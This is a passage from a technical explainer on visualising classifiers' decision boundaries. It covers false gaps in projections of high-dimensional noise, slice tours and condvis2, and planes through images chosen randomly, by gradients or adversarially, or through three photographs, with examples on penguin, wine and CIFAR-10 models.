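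The conditions can fail when a few directions account for much of the variation, as they often do in images. A user can test the conditions by centring the data, computing the dot product x·y for many random pairs of points, and dividing each by the mean squared length. If many of these ratios are far from zero, the theorem gives no reason to expect Gaussian views. *A concentration theorem for projections* (2012) quantifies how the effect weakens as the projection gains dimensions, but a screen can show only two or three.

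Dümbgen and Zerial warn against concluding that data are Gaussian because several projections look Gaussian. Similarly, several random views that show no gap between classes are weak evidence that the classes overlap in the full space.

### Gaps found in noise

A search can find non-Gaussian projections even in pure noise, though they are rare among random views. Their rarity can make them seem worth finding, and *Projection Pursuit with Applications to scRNA Sequencing Data* (2019) concludes from Diaconis and Freedman's theorem that they are "rare and interesting".

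Suppose a coin toss gives each of n points in p dimensions a label of +1 or −1. A direction w and a constant b separate the labels perfectly if w·x_i + b = y_i for every point x_i with label y_i. This is a system of n linear equations with p + 1 unknowns. If n is at most p + 1 and the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), the system has a solution for every possible labelling. A plot with w as its horizontal axis then puts each class on its own vertical line, even though the labels are random.

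Perfect separation remains common with somewhat more than p + 1 points. Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, recall the classical result that a random labelling of Gaussian points in many dimensions goes from almost always separable to almost never separable as the number of points passes twice the number of dimensions. In low dimensions the change is gradual. With ten variables and 22 points in general position, exactly half of all labellings are separable.

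Even above the threshold, a guided tour with the lda index will find some apparent difference between classes. In Gaussian noise with coin-toss labels, the best direction explains on average p/(n − 1) of the variance in the labels. The table below shows the resulting distances between class centres, in within-class standard deviations, for two classes of equal size in 784 dimensions. The true distance is zero in every row.

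| Number of points | Apparent distance between class centres |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.8 |
| 2,000 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 |
| 60,000 | 0.2 |

With 1,000 points in only eight dimensions, the distance would be about 0.2. Reducing the dimensions before the search therefore helps a lot, as long as the reduction does not use the labels.

More generally, Pires and Branco (2019) proved in *High dimensionality* that when p is at least n − 1, every two-dimensional arrangement of n points is a projection of the data, up to stretching and shearing. They demonstrated this on 400 face photographs of 10,304 pixels each and on 62 colon tissue samples with measurements of 2,000 genes. For the tissue, they specified an arrangement that separated the 22 normal samples from the 40 tumours, and found a projection that showed it. The separation was still visible with only ten randomly chosen genes. They present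 this as a warning about small samples, but the genes may really differ between normal tissue and tumours. Ten variables of pure noise for the same 62 samples would put the class centres about 0.9 standard deviations apart.

This result is consistent with Diaconis and Freedman's. *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) explains that their theorem describes most projections as n and p grow, while Pires and Branco's concerns what one can find in a finite sample.

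A search without labels can fail in the same way. In *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, Grozavescu and Girolami (2026) studied searches for the direction with the lowest excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian distribution and reaches its minimum, −2, when half the points share one value and half share another. They proved that if the number of points n is even and the data contain at least n − 1 dimensions of pure Gaussian noise, some direction within the noise reaches exactly −2. With fewer noise dimensions, the false minima are shallower, but they deepen as dimensions are added.

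### Held-out points and shuffled labels

To check a gap with held-out points, a user sets aside part of the data before the search begins. When the search ends, the user projects the held-out points with the final basis A. A gap that came from chance will mostly vanish, because these points did not influence the choice of A.

Grozavescu and Girolami tested how much this helps, using synthetic data with two real clusters and many added noise dimensions. On new points, the directions found by the unrestricted search had an excess kurtosis near zero, which showed that they were false. With 800 validation points, however, a false direction could still rank above the true one by chance. With 12,800 the ranking was correct, but the search had never found the true direction, so the check could not select it. Restricting the search to a subspace known to contain the clusters did work, but someone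 exploring an unfamiliar network rarely has that knowledge.

Shuffling keeps the points and assigns their labels in random order, which breaks any link between the two. For each of many shuffles, the user repeats the entire search and records the best index value. If the labels were unrelated to the points, the real labels would score higher than all of 99 shuffled versions only 1 time in 100. The user also has to repeat any earlier step that used the labels, such as choosing variables, for each shuffle.

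Shuffling labels cannot test an index that ignores them, such as the holes index. Pires and Branco recommend instead generating artificial datasets of the same size as the real one, with similar means and variances, and analysing them the same way. They did this for five outlier detection methods, each set to flag 2.5% of Gaussian points, or one in 40. One method flagged 10 of the 40 real tumour samples, but it also flagged a median of 12 of 40 simulated points, so its output was no evidence that those samples were unusual.

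Huang and colleagues approach the same question mathematically. They determine which one-dimensional distributions a broad class of search algorithms, including many gradient-based ones, can find by projecting Gaussian noise, given the ratio of points to dimensions. A projection suggests real structure only if its distribution falls outside that set. Their result holds in the limit of many points and dimensions, so a simulation is more practical for a particular dataset.

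When the colours show a network's predictions instead of true labels, held-out points are easier to obtain, because the network can label any new input. If the gap between the two groups persists on new inputs, the direction is related to the network's output for inputs of that kind. The gap does not show where the decision boundary is, because the boundary could run anywhere through the empty space between the groups.

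### How far a tour helps

Changing the projection gradually helps separate points that overlap on the screen. If two such points lie a distance D apart in the orthogonal space, tilting one screen axis by 10° directly toward their difference moves them 0.17D apart on the screen. Three-dimensional data leave only one direction in which to tilt, but 784-dimensional data leave 782 orthogonal directions, so a random 10° tilt typically separates the points by only 0.006D.

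A grand tour that moves to a new target every two seconds shows 1,800 target planes in an hour. Covering every view of ten variables would take trillions, as calculated in the previous section.

Seeing one flat boundary takes much less than full coverage, because the viewer needs only one plane that lies close to the boundary's normal. The probability that a random plane lies within 30° of a given direction is (1/2)^(p−2), which is 1 in 4 for four dimensions, 1 in 256 for ten, and 1 in 262,144 for twenty. The hour-long tour would include about seven target planes this close in ten dimensions, but would have less than a 1% chance of including any in twenty. For 784 pixels, the probability per plane is about 10^−235. In the Gaussian example, even a plane within 30° would leave up to a sixth of the points on the wrong side of the best line. A guided tour is more likely to find a close plane,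 but this kind of search also finds gaps in noise.

Viewers of a grand tour also search, because they choose which view to remember. If someone watches 1,800 random views of noise and saves the one with the clearest gap, a test that ignores the other 1,799 will typically give a probability of about 1 in 1,800. Dümbgen and Zerial show that, under Diaconis and Freedman's conditions, treating several random views as independent is generally conservative. A user can therefore multiply the test's probability by the number of views, which here gives about 1, so the gap is not evidence of structure.

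That correction does not apply when the user drags the axes, because each movement depends on what the last one showed. Reserved points still work if the user saves the basis before displaying those points. If the user looks at them and then chooses a different view, they have become part of the search, and checking the new view requires fresh points.

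## Slices with a thickness and a movable centre

A slice tour turns the viewing plane like an ordinary tour, but highlights only the points near the plane and fades or hides the rest. This reduces the overlap between points that look close on the screen but are far apart in the orthogonal space. Laa and colleagues described the method in 2019 and added it to the R package tourr. An older program, XGobi, could already slice a tour, but its documentation did not mention the feature.

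A thick slice is partly a section and partly a projection. The program selects the points near the plane, as in a section, and then projects them onto the screen. *Section Pursuit*, a talk on searching for such views, calls them "prosections", a term from Furnas and Buja.

### Distance from the plane

The columns a_1 and a_2 of the projection basis fix the orientation of the plane, and the slice centre c fixes its position. For each sample point x_i, the program removes the parts that lie along the two screen axes:

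x_i' = x_i − (x_i·a_1)a_1 − (x_i·a_2)a_2.

It does the same with c to get c'. The distance from the point to the plane through c is then

v_i = |x_i' − c'|,

and the point belongs to the slice if v_i is less than the thickness h.

Suppose there are four variables and the screen shows variables 1 and 2. The point (0.3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4) has the orthogonal part (0, 0, 0.3, 0.4), so it lies 0.5 from the slice plane when the centre c is at the origin. Moving c to (0, 0, 0.3, 0) reduces the distance to 0.4. Changing the first two coordinates of c doesn't affect the distance, because it only moves c within the plane.

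In three dimensions, the slice is a slab 2h thick. In higher dimensions, the plane no longer has a front and a back. The slice contains all points within distance h of the plane, so its cross-section in the orthogonal space is a ball of radius h.

A user can explore that space by moving c along one variable. If the variable's handle on the screen has length r, moving c by δ moves the plane by δ√(1 − r²). The plane moves 0.8 times as far as c when r = 0.6, and does not move when the handle is on the rim (r = 1). tourr's *Manually slice along a variable axis* documents a function that animates this movement, by default in 20 steps. The centre moves from the middle of the data to one side, back through the middle to the other side, and back again.

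Turning the plane can also change the slice's distance from the middle of the data, even when c stays fixed. Laa and colleagues showed this with points on a hollow sphere of radius 1 and a centre at (0.7, 0.7, 0.7), just outside the sphere. When the plane contained the line from the sphere's middle to c, the slice showed a circle of radius 1. The circle shrank as the plane tilted away from that line, and the slice was empty when the plane was perpendicular to it. In p dimensions, a random plane through c typically lies about √((p − 2)/p) times the length of c from the middle. This is 58% of the length in three dimensions and 99.9% in 784, so a grand tour around an off-centre point in pixel space almost never cuts through the middle.

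### Choosing the thickness

Thick slices still mix classes. If the normal of a flat boundary makes an angle θ with the viewing plane, the boundary's position on the screen varies by up to h·tan θ in each direction within the slice. With h = 0.5 and θ = 45°, the classes overlap in a band 1 unit wide. For the ball inside a shell, a slice through the middle with h = 0.5 contains both classes between radii 0.87 and 1, where an exact slice would show a sharp circle.

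Thin slices contain few points. To estimate how many, Laa and colleagues assume that the points fill a p-dimensional ball of radius R evenly and that the plane passes through its centre. The points with a given orthogonal part, at distance v from the plane, fill a disc of area π(R² − v²). The amount of orthogonal space at distance v grows as v^(p−3). Adding up the product of the two from 0 to h, and dividing by the total from 0 to R, gives the share of points in the slice:

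share = ½·(h/R)^(p−2)·(p − (p − 2)(h/R)²).

The following table gives the results for a slice with h equal to half the radius:

| Dimensions p | Share of points in the slice | Sample needed for 100 points in the slice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44% | 230 |
| 10 | 1.6% | 6,400 |
| 20 | 0.003% | 3.4 million |
| 50 | 7 in 10^14 | 1.5 × 10^15 |

For thin slices, the 2019 preprint also gives a shorter approximation, ½(h/R)^(p−2), which leaves out a factor of p. In ten dimensions with h/R = 0.5, it gives 0.2%, but the correct share is 1.6%.

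The preprint's rule for choosing h uses the same approximation. For data of radius 1, it sets h = ε^(1/(p−2)), where ε is 0.1 by default, so that slices in different dimensions contain roughly the same share of points. The full formula gives shares of 15% in three dimensions, 22% in five and 32% in fifty. The share only about doubles, but h rises from 0.1 to 0.46 and then to 0.95, so a default slice in fifty dimensions includes points almost as far from the plane as the data extend. In 784 dimensions, a slice would need h = 0.995R to contain a tenth of the points, which would give plenty of points to draw but show little about what happens near the plane.

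Real data are less evenly spread than in the model, so a slice through a dense region contains more points than the formula predicts. Thin slices work well when a small structure lies in the middle of a large sample. For a statistics meeting in 1986, David Coleman simulated a five-variable dataset in which some points near the centre spell "EUREKA". Other points usually hide the word in projections, but Laa and colleagues made it visible with a slice at ε = 0.0005 and some zooming.

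A program can also search for informative slices. *Hole or grain?* (Laa, Cook and colleagues, 2020) defines an index that compares the distribution of points inside a slice with the distribution outside it. A guided tour can use this index to move towards slices with unusually empty or crowded areas. One of the paper's applications is finding decision boundaries.

### Slicing a classifier's predictions

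Laa and colleagues slice a classifier using the same kind of dense grid of predictions that they toured by dragging axes. They first slice through the centre, where the regions of the different classes are likely to meet. Then they move the slice's centre along one variable to see how far a class extends in that direction.

Wickham and colleagues found that sampling points on a regular grid can produce distracting patterns, and that uniformly random points have to be very numerous before they look like a continuous surface. They generally prefer non-aligned sampling, which spreads points evenly without placing them in straight rows.

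A regular grid can also produce false gaps. With ten values per variable from −2 to 2, neighbouring values are 0.44 apart. If the screen shows two of four variables and c lies midway between grid values on the other two, the nearest grid points are 0.31 from the plane. A slice with h = 0.3 is then empty, although the classifier makes a prediction at every point on the plane.

A program can find the boundary by looking for points where the class probabilities are nearly equal. If the classifier gives no probabilities, the program can instead keep the points that have a neighbour from another class. Wickham and colleagues put the practical limit of their neighbour method at around 20,000 points, because it computes the distance between every pair of points. That limit allows about seven values per variable in five dimensions, and fewer than three per variable in ten dimensions.

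### Five measurements of wine

Wickham and colleagues trained a support vector machine with a polynomial kernel, which allows curved boundaries, to recognise the three grape varieties from colour, phenols, flavonoids, proline and dilution. They toured projections of its predictions and described the boundaries as largely linear, with a "bubble" of one variety extending into the regions of the other two.

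Laa and colleagues sliced a model of the same kind, whose almost linear boundary turned out to be curved near the centre. In the slice, the region of one variety tended to wrap around that of another. The third variety disappeared, and they took this as a sign that it occupied the outer edge of the space.

Wickham and colleagues found the bubble without slicing, so the projections had not completely hidden the curvature. But they had to persevere to find informative views, and the slice shows more directly that the curvature lies near the middle of the data. The missing variety is harder to interpret from a single view. Every plane through the centre also reaches the outer edge of the data in two dimensions, so turning the plane could bring that variety back.

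### Three species of penguin

The most detailed example continues Laa and colleagues' comparison of a random forest and a linear discriminant analysis on penguin data. The species are Adelie, Chinstrap and Gentoo, and the measurements are bill length, bill depth, flipper length and body mass. Laa and colleagues rescaled each variable to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so all distances below are in standard deviations.

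They began with the view in which the forest's regions looked like blocks. When they projected the real penguins onto this plane, the three species formed distinct clusters, but the predicted regions of both models overlapped. The overlap had to come from the dimensions orthogonal to the plane, because the grid covered combinations of measurements that no penguin in the data had.

A slice through the centre with h = 0.5 removed much of the overlap, but some Chinstrap and Gentoo predictions still overlapped in both models. The view did not include bill depth, which helps separate Gentoo penguins from the others. Dragging bill depth into the view, with the centre unchanged, removed most of the remaining overlap.

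The boundary between Adelie and Chinstrap was now very similar in the two models, but the boundary between Chinstrap and Gentoo differed. In the forest, this second boundary was nearly straight and followed a combination of bill depth and flipper length, although each tree splits on only one variable at a time. Laa and colleagues explain that either variable alone separates most of the Gentoo penguins, so some trees split on bill depth and others on flipper length. In the linear model, the boundary was an oblique line about halfway between the group means, and the space was divided into three areas of similar size.

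After comparing both pictures with the data on real penguins, the researchers judged that the forest's boundary ran too close to the Chinstraps and might misclassify new birds. They thought the linear model's boundary was better placed for all three species. They judged this by eye from one orientation, and error rates on new penguins would test it more directly.

Next they returned to the first view and moved the centre c along bill depth. Since the view did not include bill depth, moving c by 1.5 moved the plane by the full 1.5. They also sliced the real penguin data, with h = 1.5 to include enough observations.

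| Centre of the slice | Random forest | Linear discriminant analysis | Real penguins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill depth +1.5 | Almost no Gentoo, stepped boundary between the other two | Almost no Gentoo, similar boundary without steps | Almost no Gentoo |
| Bill depth −1.5 | All three species | Mostly Gentoo | Mostly Gentoo |

At low bill depth, the models' predictions differ for combinations of measurements that had no training examples. The linear model extends its flat boundaries into this empty space, and the forest extends its blocks. The data on real penguins can't show which model is correct there. The slice of real penguins is also much thicker than the model slices at the centre, which used h = 0.5. With c = −1.5 and h = 1.5, it can include birds with any bill depth from −3 up to the average.

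The procedure uses only a model's predictions, so it can also be applied to neural networks. Wickham and colleagues' R package classifly, which supplied the penguin predictions, accepts them too. The wine and penguin models are not neural networks, and the shapes of their regions do not indicate what shapes a network would produce.

### Conditional slices in condvis

A slice parallel to the original variables is easier to describe than an oblique one, because the user can say exactly which inputs vary and which stay fixed. *Conditional Visualisation for Statistical Models* (O’Connell, 2017) introduced the R package condvis for such slices. *Interactive Slice Visualization for Exploring Machine Learning Models* (Hurley, O’Connell and Domijan, 2021) describes the package's successor, condvis2.

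The user picks one or two variables to vary and fixes the others at a point u. The program then runs the model on a grid over the chosen variables. For a classifier with two numerical variables, the result is a map of its predictions on a plane, which is an exact slice.

The program can then draw observed cases on top of the map. It measures each case's distance d_i from u, using only the fixed variables, and converts it into a similarity score:

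s_i = max(0, 1 − d_i/σ).

The threshold σ is one standard deviation by default. A case that matches u exactly scores 1, one a quarter of the threshold away scores 0.75, and one beyond the threshold scores 0 and does not appear. As the score falls, points fade on a plain background but shrink on a coloured map, where faded points would be hard to see.

If d_i is the Euclidean distance, it equals v_i from the slice tour, so the cases form a thick slice with h = σ. By default, condvis2 instead sets d_i to the largest difference in any single fixed variable. For categorical variables such as season or sex, it normally hides any case that does not match u exactly, but the user can switch to a distance that counts mismatches.

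The user moves u by clicking on small plots of the fixed variables beside the map. The boundary can change shape considerably as u moves. O'Connell shows two sections of the same support vector machine for the wine data, one with spherical boundaries and one with boundaries he calls peculiar.

Hurley and colleagues used condvis2 to compare a random forest with a single decision tree for diagnosing glaucoma, an eye disease. Both learned from 399 cases. The forest made no errors on these and 2 on 100 test cases, while the tree made 20 and 6. They varied the forest's two most important measurements and moved u through the data. The two models had similar decision regions wherever cases were nearby.

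They then examined the tree's training errors with σ = 0, which hides every case that does not match u exactly. One patient whose glaucoma the tree had missed lay close to the tree's boundary. The forest classified this patient correctly, but not with a high probability. A healthy person whom the tree had classified as having glaucoma was far from its boundary, in an area where the forest's probabilities fluctuated. Hurley and colleagues concluded that glaucoma is difficult to predict in this region from these data, which would not have been clear from the forest's perfect training score.

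When σ is above zero, a correctly classified case on a conditional slice can look like an error because its colour differs from the map behind it. The map shows the prediction for someone with the fixed values in u, whereas the case has its own values for those variables. Setting u to that case's values and σ to zero removes the ambiguity.

condvis2 supports more than 30 kinds of model, including neural networks, and needs only their predictions. Hurley and colleagues say that it copes with up to about 100,000 cases and 30 inputs. Beyond that they advise choosing a subset of important inputs and leaving the others at constant values. If the choice is poor, the map does not represent the model's behaviour for the cases drawn on it.

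### Slices through empty regions

A model makes a prediction at every point of a slice, including points far from any data. O'Connell notes that most exact sections contain no observed cases, except in well-designed experiments or when the fixed variables are categorical.

His example is a support vector machine that predicts children's lung capacity from sex, age, height and whether they smoke. The model predicts a number rather than a class, but the same problem arises with classifiers. In a section at age 14, it predicts a slightly lower capacity for smokers, and nearby cases show the same pattern. In a section at age 6, it predicts a higher capacity for smokers, but there are no smokers near that section, so the prediction is an unsupported extrapolation. This difference can be seen only from the observed cases, not from the model's curve.

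A user can easily move the slice into an empty region. In a dataset on bicycle rentals, Hurley and colleagues moved u to a humidity of 90% and a wind speed of 10 km per hour with one click, and only one barely visible case remained. To avoid this, condvis2 offers automatic paths through regions that contain cases. The simplest path takes its fixed values from randomly chosen cases. Two others divide the cases into clusters. One visits the mean of each cluster, and the other visits its medoid, a typical case from that cluster.

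To test these paths, Hurley and colleagues generated 30 section points for each of four tables with 2,000 rows and 15 numerical variables. They then counted how many cases were visible on average at the default threshold:

| Data | Random cases | Cluster means | Cluster medoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decathlon results | 8.2 | 23.3 | 22.4 |
| House sales in Ames, Iowa | 16.0 | 33.6 | 25.4 |
| Simulated, normal | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
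| Simulated, uniform | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Real data did much better because their variables are related and the cases cluster, but the best average was still only 34 cases out of 2,000, or 1.7%. A path through the data also misses empty regions, where a model might behave strangely because it has no examples. Someone checking for such behaviour has to enter those regions deliberately and treat what they see as extrapolation.

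Other paths in condvis2 visit cases that the model gets wrong or on which several models disagree. These paths help users find problems, but make the problems seem more common than they are.

### Where prediction grids fail

The slice tour needs predictions throughout the space because the plane may turn in any direction. With 20 values per variable, a grid has 160,000 points in four dimensions and about 10^13 in ten. At a million predictions a second, the ten-dimensional grid would take about four months.

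Most of that work would also go into empty regions. The largest ball that fits inside a cube takes up 31% of its volume in four dimensions, but only 0.25% in ten. Almost all the points of a grid over the full range of ten variables therefore lie in the corners, where several variables take extreme values at once. Few real cases lie there unless the variables are strongly related, and then the cases occupy only a small part of the cube.

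Using random points delays the problem until the slice is thinner or the dimension is higher. If a million points are spread evenly through a ten-dimensional ball, a central slice with h/R = 0.5 contains about 15,600 of them, but only 12 if the user reduces h/R to 0.2 to get a sharper boundary. In twenty dimensions, even the thicker slice contains only about 30.

condvis2 avoids this by computing predictions only where it will draw them. A map with 20 values on each of two variables takes 400 predictions, regardless of how many variables the user has fixed. The price is that each new position of u requires a new set of predictions and that the plane must stay parallel to the original axes. For a classifier of MNIST digits, such a plane changes the brightness of two pixels and leaves the other 782 as they are. Showing a change of slant or stroke thickness takes a plane that runs obliquely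 through pixel space.

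## Planes through a chosen input

An exact slice can cut through pixel space at any angle because it needs predictions only on the plane it shows. The user picks an input x0 and two perpendicular directions, u and v, and the program runs the network at x0 + s·u + t·v for every grid position (s, t). A 200 by 200 grid takes 40,000 forward passes (runs of the network from input to logits), whether the input is an MNIST digit with 784 values or a 224 by 224 color photograph with 150,528. Each pass is slower for larger inputs.

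If a graphics card classifies 10,000 images a second, the full slice takes four seconds and a preview of 50 by 50 positions takes a quarter of a second. A program can therefore redraw the preview while the user drags a control and draw the full slice when the user lets go.

The user can change the input, the directions, the range of s and t, and the training checkpoint, which is a copy of the network's weights saved partway through training. In *SplineCam*, Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) kept the plane fixed and changed the checkpoint. They trained a five-layer network to tell Egyptian cats from tabby cats. On two planes through photographs from the dataset, the boundary hardly moved between epochs 50 and 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). It then changed suddenly before epoch 150, and on one plane it left the displayed area. A user who viewed only the later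 checkpoints on that plane would see a single class and would have to widen the range of s and t to look for the boundary.

Such a comparison needs the same plane at every checkpoint. If u depends on the network, as a gradient does, the program should compute u once and reuse it.

### What a random plane shows

The simplest choice is to draw u and v at random. In pixel space, this makes the boundary look much farther away than it is.

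Suppose the boundary near x0 is flat, with unit normal w, at distance r. Moving from x0 to x0 + s·u + t·v covers a distance of s(u·w) + t(v·w) towards the boundary, so the slice shows the boundary as the straight line

s(u·w) + t(v·w) = r.

This line lies at a distance of r/√((u·w)² + (v·w)²) from the middle of the picture. The square root is |A'w|, where u and v are the columns of A, and for a random plane it is typically about √(2/p). The boundary therefore appears at about

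r·√(p/2).

The formula for the length of a vector's projection onto a random plane also gives the spread:

| Input | r·√(p/2) | Median distance shown | Middle 80% of random planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, p = 784 | 20r | 24r | 13r to 61r |
| CIFAR-10, p = 3,072 | 39r | 47r | 26r to 121r |
| 224-by-224 photograph, p = 150,528 | 274r | 330r | 181r to 845r |

Suppose a CIFAR-10 image lies r = 0.1 from the boundary. A typical random plane then shows the boundary 3.9 from the image. If the boundary is flat and s and t run from −1 to 1, at most about one random plane in 2,000 shows it, and the others are a single colour. To see the boundary in a typical plane, the user has to widen the range to about −4 to 4. At a distance of 4, the noise shifts a typical pixel value by 18 of its 256 levels and is easily visible.

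Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, derived the same square-root factor for random subspaces of any dimension m. For a flat boundary, the shortest perturbation within the subspace that changes the class has length about √(p/m) times r. This length is about √p · r for a random line (m = 1), about √(p/2) · r for a random plane (m = 2), and exactly r for the whole space (m = p).

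They checked the rule on four image networks, with 1,000 random samples for each. In subspaces with a hundredth of the full dimension, where the rule predicts a factor of 10, the measured lengths were on average 4% to 10% greater than predicted. The standard deviation was 6% to 8% for the large photographs of ImageNet but 34% for MNIST, whose subspaces had only about eight dimensions. They did not test planes, which have a much smaller fraction of the full dimension, 1/392 for MNIST and 1/75,264 for the photographs.

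Curvature matters more on a random plane because it meets the boundary farther from x0. Suppose the image x0 lies r inside the surface of a ball of radius 100r in CIFAR-10 space, and its class fills that ball. A typical random plane then meets the boundary about 12r from x0, whereas it would meet a flat boundary at 39r. If the other class fills such a ball and x0 lies r outside it, the same plane misses the ball.

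Fawzi and colleagues' theorem for curved boundaries applies only when the boundary is very flat. For a plane in CIFAR-10 space and a guarantee of 80%, the radius of curvature must be at least 420,000 times r. Real networks may not meet this condition, so r·√(p/2) is a reference value for a flat boundary, and the boundary in an actual slice may be nearer or farther.

### Gradient and adversarial directions

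A slice is far more informative when one of its directions leads towards the boundary. The loss, which training reduces, is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Its gradient with respect to the pixels points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In 2016, Warde-Farley and Goodfellow drew slices with one axis taken from the loss gradient and the other perpendicular to it.

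The gradient describes the network's behaviour only very close to x0, so it may point away from the nearest part of a curved boundary. An adversarial search takes more computation but follows the network's output all the way to the boundary. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) note that the shortest class-changing perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary where they meet. If u points along that perturbation, the slice passes through the nearest boundary point and shows it at its true distance r.

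An adversarial slice correctly shows how small a harmful change can be, but it greatly exaggerates how likely a random change is to do harm, because it makes too much of the surrounding space look close to the boundary. A flat boundary appears in the slice as a straight line at s = r. A third of all directions within the slice reach this line within a distance of 2r, so the input image looks exposed on a whole side. In the full 784 dimensions of MNIST, fewer than one direction in 10^48 reaches the boundary within that distance.

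Researchers still use both designs. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* applies gradient slices to ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, with and without a filter modelled on the retina. The horizontal direction is the average of ten random samples of the gradient, and the vertical direction is a random direction perpendicular to it. In slices around a truck image, only the network with the filter had a roughly circular boundary. When an attack changed the image over 100 steps, that boundary kept its shape fairly well, while the region that an adversarially trained network classified correctly shifted quickly.

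The horizontal direction comes from each network's own gradient, so these pictures show different networks on different planes. A circle could mean that the boundary is about equally far away on all sides, or that the gradient did not point towards its nearest part. Running an adversarial search on each network and drawing the resulting planes would help distinguish the two.

Paiton and colleagues use an adversarial direction for the horizontal axis. To choose the vertical axis, they sample many directions in a larger subspace, find the farthest boundary point, and tilt the plane to contain it. In some slices, the boundary distance grows smoothly between the two directions. Less often, the boundary bulges much farther out. Because the planes are chosen to show extremes, the pictures are better for finding irregular shapes than for judging how common they are.

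### A plane through three photographs

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, wanted slices that stay near real images. They picked three CIFAR-10 photographs x1, x2 and x3 and drew the plane that contains all three. With v1 = x2 − x1 and v2 = x3 − x1, the picture shows the network's predictions at

x1 + α·m·v1 + β·(v2 − q·v1), where q = (v1·v2)/(v1·v1) and m = max(1, |q|).

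Both α and β run from −0.1 to 1.1. The vector v2 − q·v1 is the part of v2 perpendicular to v1, and m widens the horizontal axis if x3 lies beyond x2. The printed formula omits x1 and one division by v1·v1, so it would not put the photographs at the intended positions. With both restored, x1 is at (0, 0), x2 at (1/m, 0) and x3 at (q/m, 1).

They first compared seven kinds of network on a plane through photographs of an airplane, a frog and a bird, training each kind three times from different random weights. The convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, all produced similar regions. A fully connected network, where every unit receives input from all units in the previous layer, produced more complicated and fragmented regions. The vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer consistently produced a region for automobiles, although none of the three photographs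 shows an automobile.

To measure repeatability, they counted how often two networks predicted the same class at 2,500 positions on each of 500 planes. The supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* compares this agreement with agreement on actual test photographs, and on test photographs altered by cropping, rotation, blurring and similar changes:

| Network | Test photographs | Altered photographs | Planes through three photographs |
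|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-30 | 96.2% | 84.8% | 86.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 83.7% |
| Vision transformer | 86.9% | 78.4% | 75.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.6% | 69.9% | 66.5% |

Two training runs of ResNet-18 disagree on about 4% of photographs but on 16% of the positions between photographs. A region in a slice may therefore appear in only one run, so a user who wants to draw conclusions about an architecture should redraw the same plane with a second run.

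The optimiser, the rule that updates the weights during training, also affected the regions. For ResNet-18, agreement between runs was 79.8% with Adam and 83.7% with stochastic gradient descent. It rose to 87.2% when the researchers added a method that favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

The second set of experiments varied the width of ResNet-18 by changing k, which controls the number of filters in each layer. The standard network has k = 64. Somepalli and colleagues gave 20% of the training images random wrong labels and trained each network for 4,000 epochs. Test error fell until k = 4, rose to a peak at k = 10, and then fell again at larger k, a pattern known as double descent.

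In a slice through three correctly labelled photographs, the network with k = 4 got only one of them right. With k = 10 it got all three right, but the regions around them broke into many small pieces. By k = 20 most of the pieces had merged. The number of separate regions, averaged over 1,000 planes, also peaked near k = 10, and agreement between runs dropped there. Networks trained on correct labels had a smaller peak, near k = 7.

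Test error might peak because the network needs small pockets of the wrong class around the mislabelled images, and some test images fall inside them. Or it might peak because the boundary oscillates more than the training images require. At k = 10 the mislabelled images lay barely inside their own regions, and at k = 64 they lay well inside. The typical distance from a mislabelled image to the edge of its region grew with width, while test error fell. Somepalli and colleagues concluded that the oscillation mattered more. They measured these distances along random directions, where a flat boundary typically appears about √p times farther away than it is, so the measurements describe the space around an image better than its distance to the nearest boundary.

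They also drew planes through three images whose pixels they had shuffled. These slices had large, smooth regions of only a few classes, and on uniformly random images DenseNet, a convolutional network, predicted "bird" everywhere. They argue that such uniformity is inevitable, and prove a lemma for a network output f between 0 and 1 that satisfies |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ (L/√n)·|x − y| for images of n numbers. With probability at least

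1 − L·exp(−2πnt²/L²)/(πt√n),

the output for a random image lies within t of the median. For CIFAR-10 with L = 10 and t = 0.1, the probability is at least 92%. But L = 10 means that the output needs at least 5.5 units of distance to go from 0 to 1. If a perturbation of length 0.5 lowers the probability of the correct class from nearly 1 to below one half, as can easily happen on an ordinarily trained network, L must be about 55 or more. The bound is then negative and guarantees nothing. The uniform slices are a useful observation about these networks, but the lemma doesn't explain them.

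### Straight edges and SplineCam

Wherever a ReLU network is linear in its input, it is also linear in s and t, so two logits are equal along a straight line on the slice. The boundary therefore consists of straight segments and can bend only where some unit switches between zero and positive.

For example, suppose that on some plane the difference between two logits is

f_1 − f_2 = 1 − max(0, s) − max(0, t).

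Where s and t are both positive, the boundary is the line s + t = 1. Where t is negative, the second unit contributes nothing and the boundary is s = 1. Where s is negative, the boundary is t = 1. The three pieces meet at (1, 0) and (0, 1). There is no boundary where s and t are both negative.

*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) points out that a network with a softmax layer is no longer piecewise linear, but the region of each class is still a union of polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. A plane through one of these polyhedra cuts it in a polygon.

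Humayun and colleagues use this property to compute the boundary on a plane without a pixel grid. Their program, SplineCam, works through the network layer by layer:

1. Start with a polygon on the plane. Each unit in the first layer switches along a straight line, or not at all within the polygon. Find where these lines cross each other and the polygon's edges.
2. Treat the crossings as the nodes of a graph and search it for the smallest closed loops. Each loop encloses a cell in which no first-layer unit switches.
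3. Inside each cell the first layer is linear apart from a constant, so the units of the second layer also switch along straight lines there. Compute these lines and divide the cell again.
4. Repeat for the remaining layers. In each final cell, find the line on which the two logits tie, and keep the part inside the cell where no other class scores higher.

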